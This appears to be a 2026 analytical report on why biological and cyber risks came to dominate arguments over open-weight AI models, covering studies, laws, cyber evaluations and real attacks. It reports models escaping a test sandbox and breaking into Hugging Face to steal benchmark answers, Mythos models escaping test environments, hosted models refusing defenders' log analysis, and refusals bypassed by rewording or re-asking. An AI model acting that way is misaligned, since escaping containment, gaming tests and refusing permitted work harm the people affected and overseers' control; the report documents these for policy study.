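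Biosecurity sceptics pointed to obstacles to developing biological weapons that better models would not automatically remove. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former scientists from the US and Soviet weapons programmes, told Matsakis that each stage of the work needs different, highly trained specialists. Much of their knowledge is tacit, meaning they learned it by hand in a laboratory and can't fully write it down. This knowledge matters especially in biology because living material is fragile. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security added that nobody can predict how a new pathogen will behave in a human population. On the other side, Gryphon's managing director, Rocco Casagrande, told Matsakis that the models his team tested were far better at science than he had expected. None of the four studies had participants do laboratory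 work, so they can't settle this disagreement.

### Why biology, and why in 2023

Biological weapons became the leading reason partly because the worst case was so deadly. Soice and colleagues noted that COVID-19 had killed at least 20 million people, more than a large nuclear device would kill in a major city. Seger and colleagues defined the risks that mattered by their scale, and Gopal and colleagues proposed a liability rule that applied only to catastrophes. Severity doesn't explain the timing, because a man-made pandemic would have been just as deadly in 2019, when OpenAI was worried about fake news. By 2023, however, models could give useful answers to technical questions, which GPT-2 could not. Severity alone would also have put loss of control first, since Amodei thought AI might eventually threaten humanity's existence. He expected the biological danger sooner, and the combination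 of very large harm and a near date was probably the main reason that biological weapons came first.

The people raising the alarm also came from a field already used to keeping secrets. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who helped write both experimental papers, had published a paper in 2022, before the chatbot experiments, about a future in which thousands of people could release new pandemics. Gopal and colleagues blanked out key information and offered further chat logs only on request, and OpenAI withheld its tasks and marking scheme. For researchers who already decide which laboratory methods are too dangerous to publish, withholding a model's weights is a small step. This accounts well for the way they argued and for how the argument lasted on so little public evidence. Outsiders could not check a claim about unpublished routes to a virus the way they could check whether a predicted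 flood of spam had arrived.

1a3orn suspected that funding explained the focus on biological weapons. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker linked to the effective altruism movement, had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI, and it funded the Gopal study. 1a3orn thought Open Philanthropy might have funded, in good faith, experiments that happened to lack controls, or might have wanted research to cite in support of a policy it already favoured. The researchers and AI companies also have close professional ties. Gryphon tested Claude for Anthropic, then wrote and graded the tasks in OpenAI's study.

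Evidence for the more cynical reading is thin. An employee of another organisation that Open Philanthropy funded could recall only one project there that the funder had initiated. Open Philanthropy had also supported the Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher argued that knowledge is a much smaller obstacle to making a bioweapon than the work of developing one. OpenAI reported an inconclusive result despite Gryphon's role. Another commenter suggested, more convincingly, that people who worked on AI safety took the biological findings on trust because the subject was outside their field. This fits Matsakis's finding that AI researchers who warned of bioweapons rarely mentioned the objections of people who study such weapons.

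Governments also already knew how to regulate weapons. Anthropic recommended testing for national security risks partly because governments are "naturally familiar with" this area. The United States had even restricted weapons information before, despite its strong protection of speech. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein campaigned to outlaw bomb recipes on the internet, and Congress later banned sharing them in narrow circumstances, apparently to little effect. This evidence is circumstantial, and it bears more on why officials listened than on why researchers spoke up. It also applies to cyberattacks about as well as to biological weapons. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 named biosecurity and cybersecurity together, so familiarity with security threats may explain why both displaced disinformation, but not why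 biology came first.

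## The case for biology: restrict software only for harms that could kill very many people

People who put biological weapons first in 2023 pointed to an enormous possible death toll and a near date. Behind their warnings lies a more general argument about when anyone should restrict software at all. It has five premises:

1. Restricting published software is costly, so only a very grave harm can justify it.
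2. A pandemic is such a harm.
3. Capable models could enable more people to start one.
4. Defences against a pandemic take years to build.
5. Nobody can withdraw a model's weights after publication.

If all five are true, developers should withhold the weights of any model that would substantially help someone cause a pandemic. They may publish other capable models, even though some people will use them for spam or fraud. The argument is therefore also a case against restricting most open models.

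### The cost of restriction

In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter from the same month, says that openly published software now supports most of the internet. Withholding a model denies such benefits to everyone, most of whom would have done no harm.

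A high bar for single disasters allows harms that are small each time but very common. A fraud that takes $1,000 from each of a million people costs as much as one billion-dollar catastrophe. Defenders of the bar can answer that common harms give society a chance to learn. Banks and police see the fraud, adjust to it and go after the fraudsters, while the software stays available to everyone else. A pandemic might do most of its damage before anyone had learned from it. This answer works well for stolen money, which a bank can refund, but badly for someone whose abuse images are circulating, because no later adjustment gets the images back.

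### How deadly a biological attack could be

Few weapons have killed on the scale that disease has. Smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, explains that biology is different because a released agent copies itself, spreads from person to person and evolves, so a small attack can become a large one without further effort by the attacker.

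That explanation covers only contagious pathogens. Nerve gas doesn't multiply, and anthrax rarely passes between people, so the severity argument is much weaker for the rest of the CBRN category.

Actual biological attacks have killed far fewer people than the Aztec epidemic. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and they remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. Steph Batalis of Georgetown's CSET told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in all of history. Ordinary crime has killed far more people, but past deaths are a poor guide to the danger when a single attack could kill more people than all the earlier ones combined. The record is good evidence that people seldom try, but weak evidence about what a contagious agent would do if somebody succeeded, so the argument depends heavily on whether AI makes success more likely.

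### Whether models widen the circle

Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". Very few people now have both the skill to make a biological weapon and the wish to use one, but if a model supplied the skill, the wish would be the only requirement left.

Sceptics reply that the wish to kill many people may already be scarcer than the skill. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, and hardly any of those graduates carry out attacks. Skill may also be harder to supply than it seems. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices five laboratory tasks, with help from either a leading mid-2025 language model or the internet without AI. Only 5–7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the model made no significant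 difference. Participants often named YouTube as their most useful resource.

This objection has two good answers. First, if ten times as many people become capable of an attack, they may include someone who wants to carry one out, even if that wish is rare. Second, models have become good at giving the practical advice that novices lack. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to fix experiments that have gone wrong, and OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it. The models of late 2026 are also far more capable than those in the Active Site trial.

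Even so, this is the least secure of the five premises. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about trained people, such as a disgruntled virologist using AI, than about novices. A trial with novices can't measure that danger. But if AI mainly helps existing experts, it makes a small group more dangerous rather than enabling many more people to cause a pandemic.

### Whether defence can keep up

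Amodei's July statement contains the clearest recent version of the claim that biology favours the attacker. Amodei worries that sufficiently capable models could quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". Amodei's example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that developed and delivered COVID-19 vaccines. An attacker needs one pathogen to work once, whereas a defender has to develop, test and manufacture a countermeasure and get it to a whole population.

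Anthropic's framework suggests that biological defenses take much longer to put in place than software fixes. It asks governments to fund the handling of newly reported software flaws within seven days. For biology, it recommends disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure, which it warns take years and can't be set up in a crisis. Some software weaknesses can't be fixed quickly either, since the framework also describes old equipment in water and power systems that can no longer receive security updates and that operators will have to replace.

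However, many defences against a biological attack can be prepared in advance, without knowing which pathogen will be used. Respirators and cleaner indoor air work against many diseases. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences whether or not the customer used AI. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the vast majority of useful measures against biological risk have nothing to do with AI. Batalis thought that closing these basic gaps would achieve the most for the money. On this view, buying masks and screening DNA are better ways to reduce the risk than withholding models.

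Governments have not closed the gaps. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would have required federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. President Trump rescinded that order and issued a broader one, but the deadline for a new screening framework passed without one. In early 2026, US law still did not require anyone to screen orders. The premise that defence is slow therefore still held, but as much because of political failure as because of biology. The premise supports delaying a dangerous release until better defences exist, and the case for delay should weaken as governments build them.

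### What irreversibility adds

Developers can't recall published weights, so they have a reason to delay release when test results are ambiguous. That reason applies to every kind of misuse, and it is stronger for biology only because a mistake about biological risk could kill so many people.

One developer's caution also achieves little if another developer soon publishes a similar model. In July 2026 the Chinese open model Kimi K3 came close to the best US models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei accepts that safety testing would have to be global to work. He hopes China would join limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too. That is a plausible reading of China's interests, but it is still only a hope. Without an agreement, one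 developer's restraint can at most delay the danger, and the delay helps only if someone uses it to improve defences.

### Amodei's ranking in July 2026

Amodei wrote the July statement during a dispute over Chinese models. US officials were reportedly considering restrictions, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies had signed the letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. Axios called Anthropic the most prominent holdout. Some critics accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei answered that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

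Amodei's main fear in the statement is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or severe repression. He thinks that whether anyone publishes the weights is irrelevant to this fear, and that the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret. His secondary fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models themselves may have serious alignment problems. He accepts that open models may carry a higher risk of these harms than closed ones.

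Biology thus shares second place with two other dangers. Six months earlier, Amodei had called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about" in a passage of *The Adolescence of Technology* that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted. That passage was about terrorists and disturbed individuals, so the two rankings are compatible. Amodei appears to rank biology first among the ways individuals might misuse AI, but below the conduct of powerful states.

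Amodei recommends that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, and would show whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. Amodei argues that banning American companies from using open models would not help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be terrorists.

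None of these recommendations depends on biology alone. The first two follow mainly from the fear of authoritarian states, and cyber and alignment risks would still support the call for testing. Biology matters more to Amodei's disagreement with the industry letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and his only example in the statement is biology.

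The statement leaves open what should happen to a model that fails its tests. Possible penalties in Anthropic's framework of the previous month include fines, a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, limits on access to models already in use. Limiting access can't work once people have downloaded the weights. A testing regime would therefore have to block a dangerous open model before its release, so mandatory testing could amount to a ban on publishing particular models.

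In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that Anthropic itself sells models to the US government and for defence. The firm argues that Anthropic's real worry is capability in the wrong state's hands, and that preventing this may be sound US policy but isn't a safety argument. It adds that the most instructive incident of that July involved OpenAI's own models and no open weights. Both points count against the China part of the statement, but they don't address whether a pandemic would be easier to start than to stop.

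### Two estimates of the death toll

In 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. Soon afterwards, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated the biological harm from releasing the weights of models that could definitely do this. He put it at about 100,000 additional deaths a year "in expectation", an average over many years in which nobody would die and a very few in which millions would.

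Greenblatt's estimate is relative to a world in which no such model has open weights and closed models have good safeguards. The two main inputs were COVID-19's death toll of about 30 million and the possibility that open models at this level might raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". Multiplying 30 million by exactly 0.1% gives only 30,000 deaths, so reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about a third of a percentage point, or some chance of a pandemic much worse than COVID-19. The total is a considered guess, which Greenblatt called quite uncertain. It depends most on the number of at least slightly competent bioterrorists, which publicity could increase, as it seems to have done with mass shootings.

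Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that publishing the weights, rather than selling access to the same model, would bring ordinary economic benefits that large. Taken alone, this comparison is a strong case for withholding the weights.

He nevertheless declined to urge it, because he considered AI takeover a much larger danger. He put the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study a model's internal workings and retrain it freely, which may help them learn to control later systems. They also let the public see what AI can do. On his figures, publishing a model would make up for 100,000 deaths if it reduced the later toll by one part in 16,000.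 No one can measure an effect that small, so the conclusion depends on a judgement about whether open models help safety research at all.

Greenblatt did not campaign for release either, and said it meant "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain benefit. He wanted developers who publish such models to remove virology from the training data and to support DNA screening. He also expected open weights to become harmful on balance once models could greatly speed up AI research, spread and sustain themselves without human help, or help develop new biological weapons.

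One critic replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that remains true, developers could provide most of the research benefit by publishing small models, which will take longer to become dangerous. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to move to larger models. Either way, his reasoning is a problem for the severity argument, because someone who ranks dangers strictly by the number of possible deaths may put loss of control above biology, and may then accept some biological risk to reduce the risk of losing control.

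Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, offers a more explicit calculation, for the research organisation GovAI. It covers only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus and cause an epidemic. Righetti supposed that AI lets an additional 10% of people with science degrees make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The steps run as follows:

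- The number of people able to engineer a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000.
- Fewer than one in a million of them tries in any year.
- About 20% of attacks grow into an epidemic.
- Such an epidemic kills about 2.5 million people.

The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. These figures are midpoints of simulations, so the steps don't multiply out exactly. Righetti valued the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 2,000 deaths to 8,000.

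Greenblatt's figure is about eight times Righetti's because he assumed more deaths per event. He had in mind a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, while Righetti included much smaller outbreaks. Righetti's estimated increase in the yearly chance of an epidemic is several times larger than the 0.1% that Greenblatt started from. Righetti's range for the total, from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, includes Greenblatt's estimate.

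Both calculations estimate what would happen if models gave a lot of practical help, but neither shows that they do. The Active Site trial found no such gain for novices using mid-2025 models. Righetti's figures also compare AI without added safeguards to no such AI, so they don't quite measure the marginal risk of open weights.

### Severity in legislation

Legislators in California and New York have written a version of the severity argument into law by counting only harms above a stated size. California's first attempt, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, passed both houses in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The next year he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

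When the governor first signed New York's RAISE Act, it covered harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that an amendment signed on 27 March 2026 replaced this definition with California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

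The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), by contrast, names four risks that signatories must always assess but sets no minimum number of deaths. General-purpose AI developers can sign the code to show that they comply with EU law.

| Text | Harms listed | Casualties | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; serious crimes by a model with limited oversight; comparably grave harms | "Mass casualties", with no number | $500 million, for cyberattacks and crimes only |
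| SB 53 (in force) | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes by a model without meaningful oversight; a model evading control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The same as SB 53 | The same | The same |
| EU code | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | None | None |

CBRN comes first in every list, but only SB 1047 gave it a separate rule. Under that bill, a cyberattack could qualify through financial damage alone, but a CBRN weapon had to cause mass casualties.

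The findings that introduce the California bills show which dangers legislators had in mind. SB 1047's findings list weapons of mass destruction, "such as biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons", and weapons with cyber-offensive capabilities. SB 53's findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, in that order. Neither set mentions open weights. New York's amendment, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's sentence about catastrophic capabilities but leaves out the three examples.

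The operative rules of SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from making a large model publicly available if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The developer's tests would have had to consider later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, which would have made the standard much harder to meet for an open model than for a hosted one. However, the duty to be able to shut a model down would have covered only copies under the developer's control, so developers who published weights would not have had to be able to shut down copies held by others.

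SB 53 doesn't prohibit any release, but a developer who deploys a new frontier model has to publish a report about it. Publishing weights counts as deployment, because the law's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification and copying. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law's requirements for large developers apply to five to eight companies, and the five it names are all American.

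California also wrote a form of marginal risk into both texts. SB 53 excludes dangers from information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as a chatbot). A developer can therefore cite a textbook as the other source, but not a rival's open model. This prevents the moving baseline that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned about, in which developers use each release to justify the next.

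The EU code treats openness as a factor that can aggravate any risk. The European Commission's list of possible sources of risk includes how a developer releases and distributes a model, how easily attackers can remove its safeguards, and the offence-defence balance. The code also covers whether a harm would be hard to reverse and whether a few people could cause a disproportionate amount of it. A pandemic fits both descriptions, but the code doesn't use them to rank the four risks.

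### Which harms the thresholds admit

The American thresholds are far below the death toll of a pandemic. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50. Those 64 victims exceed SB 53's threshold of 50, so a similar attack would count under the law if a model had given expert-level help. It would not have counted under an earlier draft, which had a threshold of more than 100 people according to a California State Assembly analysis. Epidemics of the size Righetti considered typical would kill about 50,000 times as many people as the SB 53 threshold. If legislators restricted software only for harms on that scale, very few misuses of AI besides spreading a contagious pathogen would qualify, while several others could reach 50 victims.

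The financial threshold covers cyberattacks. An attack that shut down ports or payment systems for a week might kill nobody and still cause more than $1 billion in damage. The threshold is roughly in proportion to the one for casualties, because $1 billion corresponds to about 120 deaths at Righetti's value of about $8 million per life. A legislator who accepts both thresholds therefore puts biology and cyber offence in the same class, even though only biology could plausibly kill millions.

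SB 53 nevertheless treats CBRN weapons and cyberattacks differently. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with a CBRN weapon even if a human does all the work, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directed an open model through each step of an attack would probably fall outside the definition, however large the damage. SB 1047 was broader, since it also covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure. Where humans misuse AI as a tool, the law now in force thus gives biological, chemical and nuclear weapons a priority that they would not get from its financial threshold alone.

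Sexual abuse imagery falls outside the American definitions for three independent reasons. It isn't among the listed harms, it seldom causes deaths or property damage, and the definitions require the harm to arise from "a single incident". If people used one open image generator to make pornographic fakes of 10,000 women, the harm to each woman would be a separate incident, so the total would not count as a catastrophe even if the threshold were lowered from 50 victims to five.

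The EU code comes closer to including such harm. It mentions CSAM and NCII among the examples developers should draw on when they look for further risks, but not among the four risks that CSET notes they must always assess. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, early drafts also included infringements of fundamental rights in the main list, but the final version dropped them. Harmful manipulation stayed on the list although it does not have to kill anyone, so the Commission evidently did not select its risks by death toll alone.

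## The case for cyber offence: a measured capability that open models reach within months

The weakest premise in the biological argument against open weights is that AI would enable many more people to carry out an attack. Researchers can test the same premise directly for cyberattacks by building a network of computers, telling a model to break into it and measuring how far it gets. Nobody can safely run such a trial with a pathogen. Criminals and spies already use AI in real cyberattacks. Open models catch up with closed ones within months, so a hacking ability that a company now sells under supervision may soon be available to anyone without supervision.

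People who consider cyber offence the main risk conclude that developers should withhold the weights of a very capable hacking model, at least until the owners of important software have fixed the flaws it can find. The dispute is mostly about whether a few months' delay is worthwhile, and whether it hurts attackers or defenders more.

### A model withheld on cyber grounds

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was 16 years old and was in the video software FFmpeg, where automated tests had run the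 faulty line of code five million times without catching it. Mythos Preview needed no human guidance to find nearly all of the flaws that Anthropic described. It also wrote many exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system.

Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon. It therefore gave early access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

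Anthropic cited cyber offence as its reason for holding the model back and did not mention biological weapons in the announcement. It was never going to publish the weights, but if a model is too dangerous to sell to the public under supervision, publishing its weights would be even more dangerous.

The public evidence supports part of what Anthropic said, although some analysts dismissed the limited release as marketing. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, found that the ability to exploit flaws had really jumped, to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The security firm AISLE had already reported that open models could detect several of the bugs Anthropic highlighted. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, explained that AISLE's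 researchers knew which pieces of code contained the bugs and gave the models only those pieces. Mythos Preview had to search whole programs, which is much harder.

Anthropic has since widened access in steps. In October 2026 it let qualifying security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. According to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026), it released Mythos 5.2 the following month, and the new model finds more vulnerabilities and was less prone to escape from its test environment. A developer can widen access in steps only if it has not released the weights.

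### How far behind open models are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured the lag in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For each, AISI looked for the closed model that performed about equally well and counted the months between their release dates.

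One of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a vulnerability, attacking a website or taking a program apart to see how it works. Eighteen tasks suit a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience, 19 suit someone with three to ten years', and eight are for experts. Each model had five attempts at every task.

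The other test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs.

| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag | Cost, open against closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | $6.12 against $15.17 a task |
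| GLM-5.2 | Network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | $46 against $85 a run |
| V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 against $12.50 a task |
| V4-Pro | Network | None; below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months | $1.19 against $85 a run |

AISI summarised these results as a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The summary fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the network, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier, and that model was not among the best at hacking. However, V4-Pro was very cheap, and an attacker who can make 70 attempts for the price of one may not need the better model. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

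AISI listed several limits:

- The network has no human defenders, and a model pays no penalty for setting off alarms.
- AISI has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, so it treats the network results as weaker evidence.
- When a model stalls, AISI can't tell whether it lacks hacking skill or can't keep a long job on course.
- AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.
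- The results say nothing about other dangers, such as biology.

AISI also warned that it can't predict from its results whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.2 came out two months after Mythos Preview, but it resembled a closed model from February. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, matched it to the same model in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). On a test of writing exploits, CAISI gave Mythos Preview more than two and a half times GLM-5.2's score. A four-month lag therefore means that the open model would have been a leading one four months earlier, not that open models will match today's best closed model in four months.

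A later estimate by Barry, also for Epoch AI, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Barry used a different index, so the two figures can't show whether the gap has widened since July.

### The test of Kimi K3

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. This gave governments eleven days to examine a leading model before anyone could download it. The government bodies UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

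The institutes ran The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench contains 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives the flawed software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the share of milestones it reaches, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. The 76% figure for the leading US models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

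| Model | ExploitBench score | Average steps on the network, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 |
| Leading US closed models | 76% | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 never reached the last milestone on ExploitBench, while the leading models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws. But Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of its ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a foothold. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack.

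The institutes had switched off the outer safeguards of the US models, which members of the public can't do. The table therefore compares the models' capabilities, and the gap between what an anonymous attacker could get from each is probably smaller. The evidence is also thin, because the way Moonshot hosted the model meant the institutes could run only some of their tests. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

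Moonshot then published the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported. The assessment is evidence that both governments took cyber risk seriously enough to test for it quickly, but it set no threshold, recommended no delay and did not change the release.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyber, and no public biological one seems to have followed. It is the only post about Kimi K3 in the list of AISI's posts up to late October 2026. AISI published two studies of biological AI that month, one on filtering the training data of open protein models and the other on whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools. CAISI had asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them than US models did, but CAISI scored only compliance and detail, not accuracy. Anzen Research, an independent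 auditor, examined Kimi K3's refusals and potentially dangerous knowledge in August, but cautioned that some of the numbers reflect the hosting company's filters.

Governments may have tested Kimi K3's biological abilities and kept the results secret, as biosecurity researchers often do. The public record can therefore show that cyber risk is easier to discuss openly, but it can't show that officials worry about it more.

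### Attacks so far

Real networks have defenders, so reports of actual attacks are a useful check on the laboratory results. In many of these reports, the model was closed or could not be identified. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a lone hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker's instructions were often vague and showed little skill, and the models supplied what was missing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and stressed that the work was authorised.

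Uren thought that a freely downloadable model, Qwen 3.6, could now do the same job. If so, open weights add little to the danger of routine hacking, because the closed models' safeguards barely slowed this attacker. Hosted models still have an advantage when their filters fail, because the company can close an account once it learns of the abuse.

In August the Israeli firm Dream reported a near-autonomous attack on Taiwan's government. Lee (2026) writes in *Dark models* that up to eight AI agents worked on it over four days in early July. They mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers had built their tool from open-source agent software, but Dream could not determine which model ran it, so the case isn't evidence for or against open weights.

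Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports the most direct evidence about open models. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using DeepSeek and other open models for routine work and malware development. TeamT5 could not always identify which model the hackers used, and the timing of the increase doesn't prove that the models caused it. The figure also counts attempts, not damage. The finding does show that experienced attackers consider open models worth using even though better closed ones exist. Lee adds that such attacks are harder to trace because the Chinese developers do not report criminal use of their models.

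Automation may also change which targets attackers choose. The Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* argues that wastewater plants have become much more worthwhile targets now that hackers can attack many at once. After attacks on such plants, the US government began a six-month pilot in Texas to find and fix their weaknesses.

People began calling October 2026 "Black October" because so many critical vulnerabilities came to light that month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has long argued for open models, asked whether the cyber risks of AI were starting to materialise. He nevertheless took reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system was working. Disclosure is often the first step towards fixing a vulnerability, and a disclosed vulnerability has not necessarily been exploited. A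 surge of disclosures could mean that defenders are winning, or that there are far more flaws than anyone can fix in time.

### Defenders need the same tools

The main reply to the case for withholding model weights is that defenders need capable models as much as attackers do. An incident in July 2026 became the standard example of this need.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a hacking benchmark. It had reduced the models' refusals to measure their full ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software through an internal server. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to get online. They then guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the benchmark. They broke into its systems with stolen credentials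 and other previously unknown flaws, and took the answers from its database.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before anyone there knew where it had come from. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading hosted models, which refused because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This also kept the passwords and other credentials in the log on those machines. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, described the incident as an American model attacking an American company and a Chinese open model helping with the defence.

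The incident is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can hinder investigators, because a filter receives the same commands whether an attacker or an investigator submits them. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) counts the incident as a reason not to ban foreign open models.

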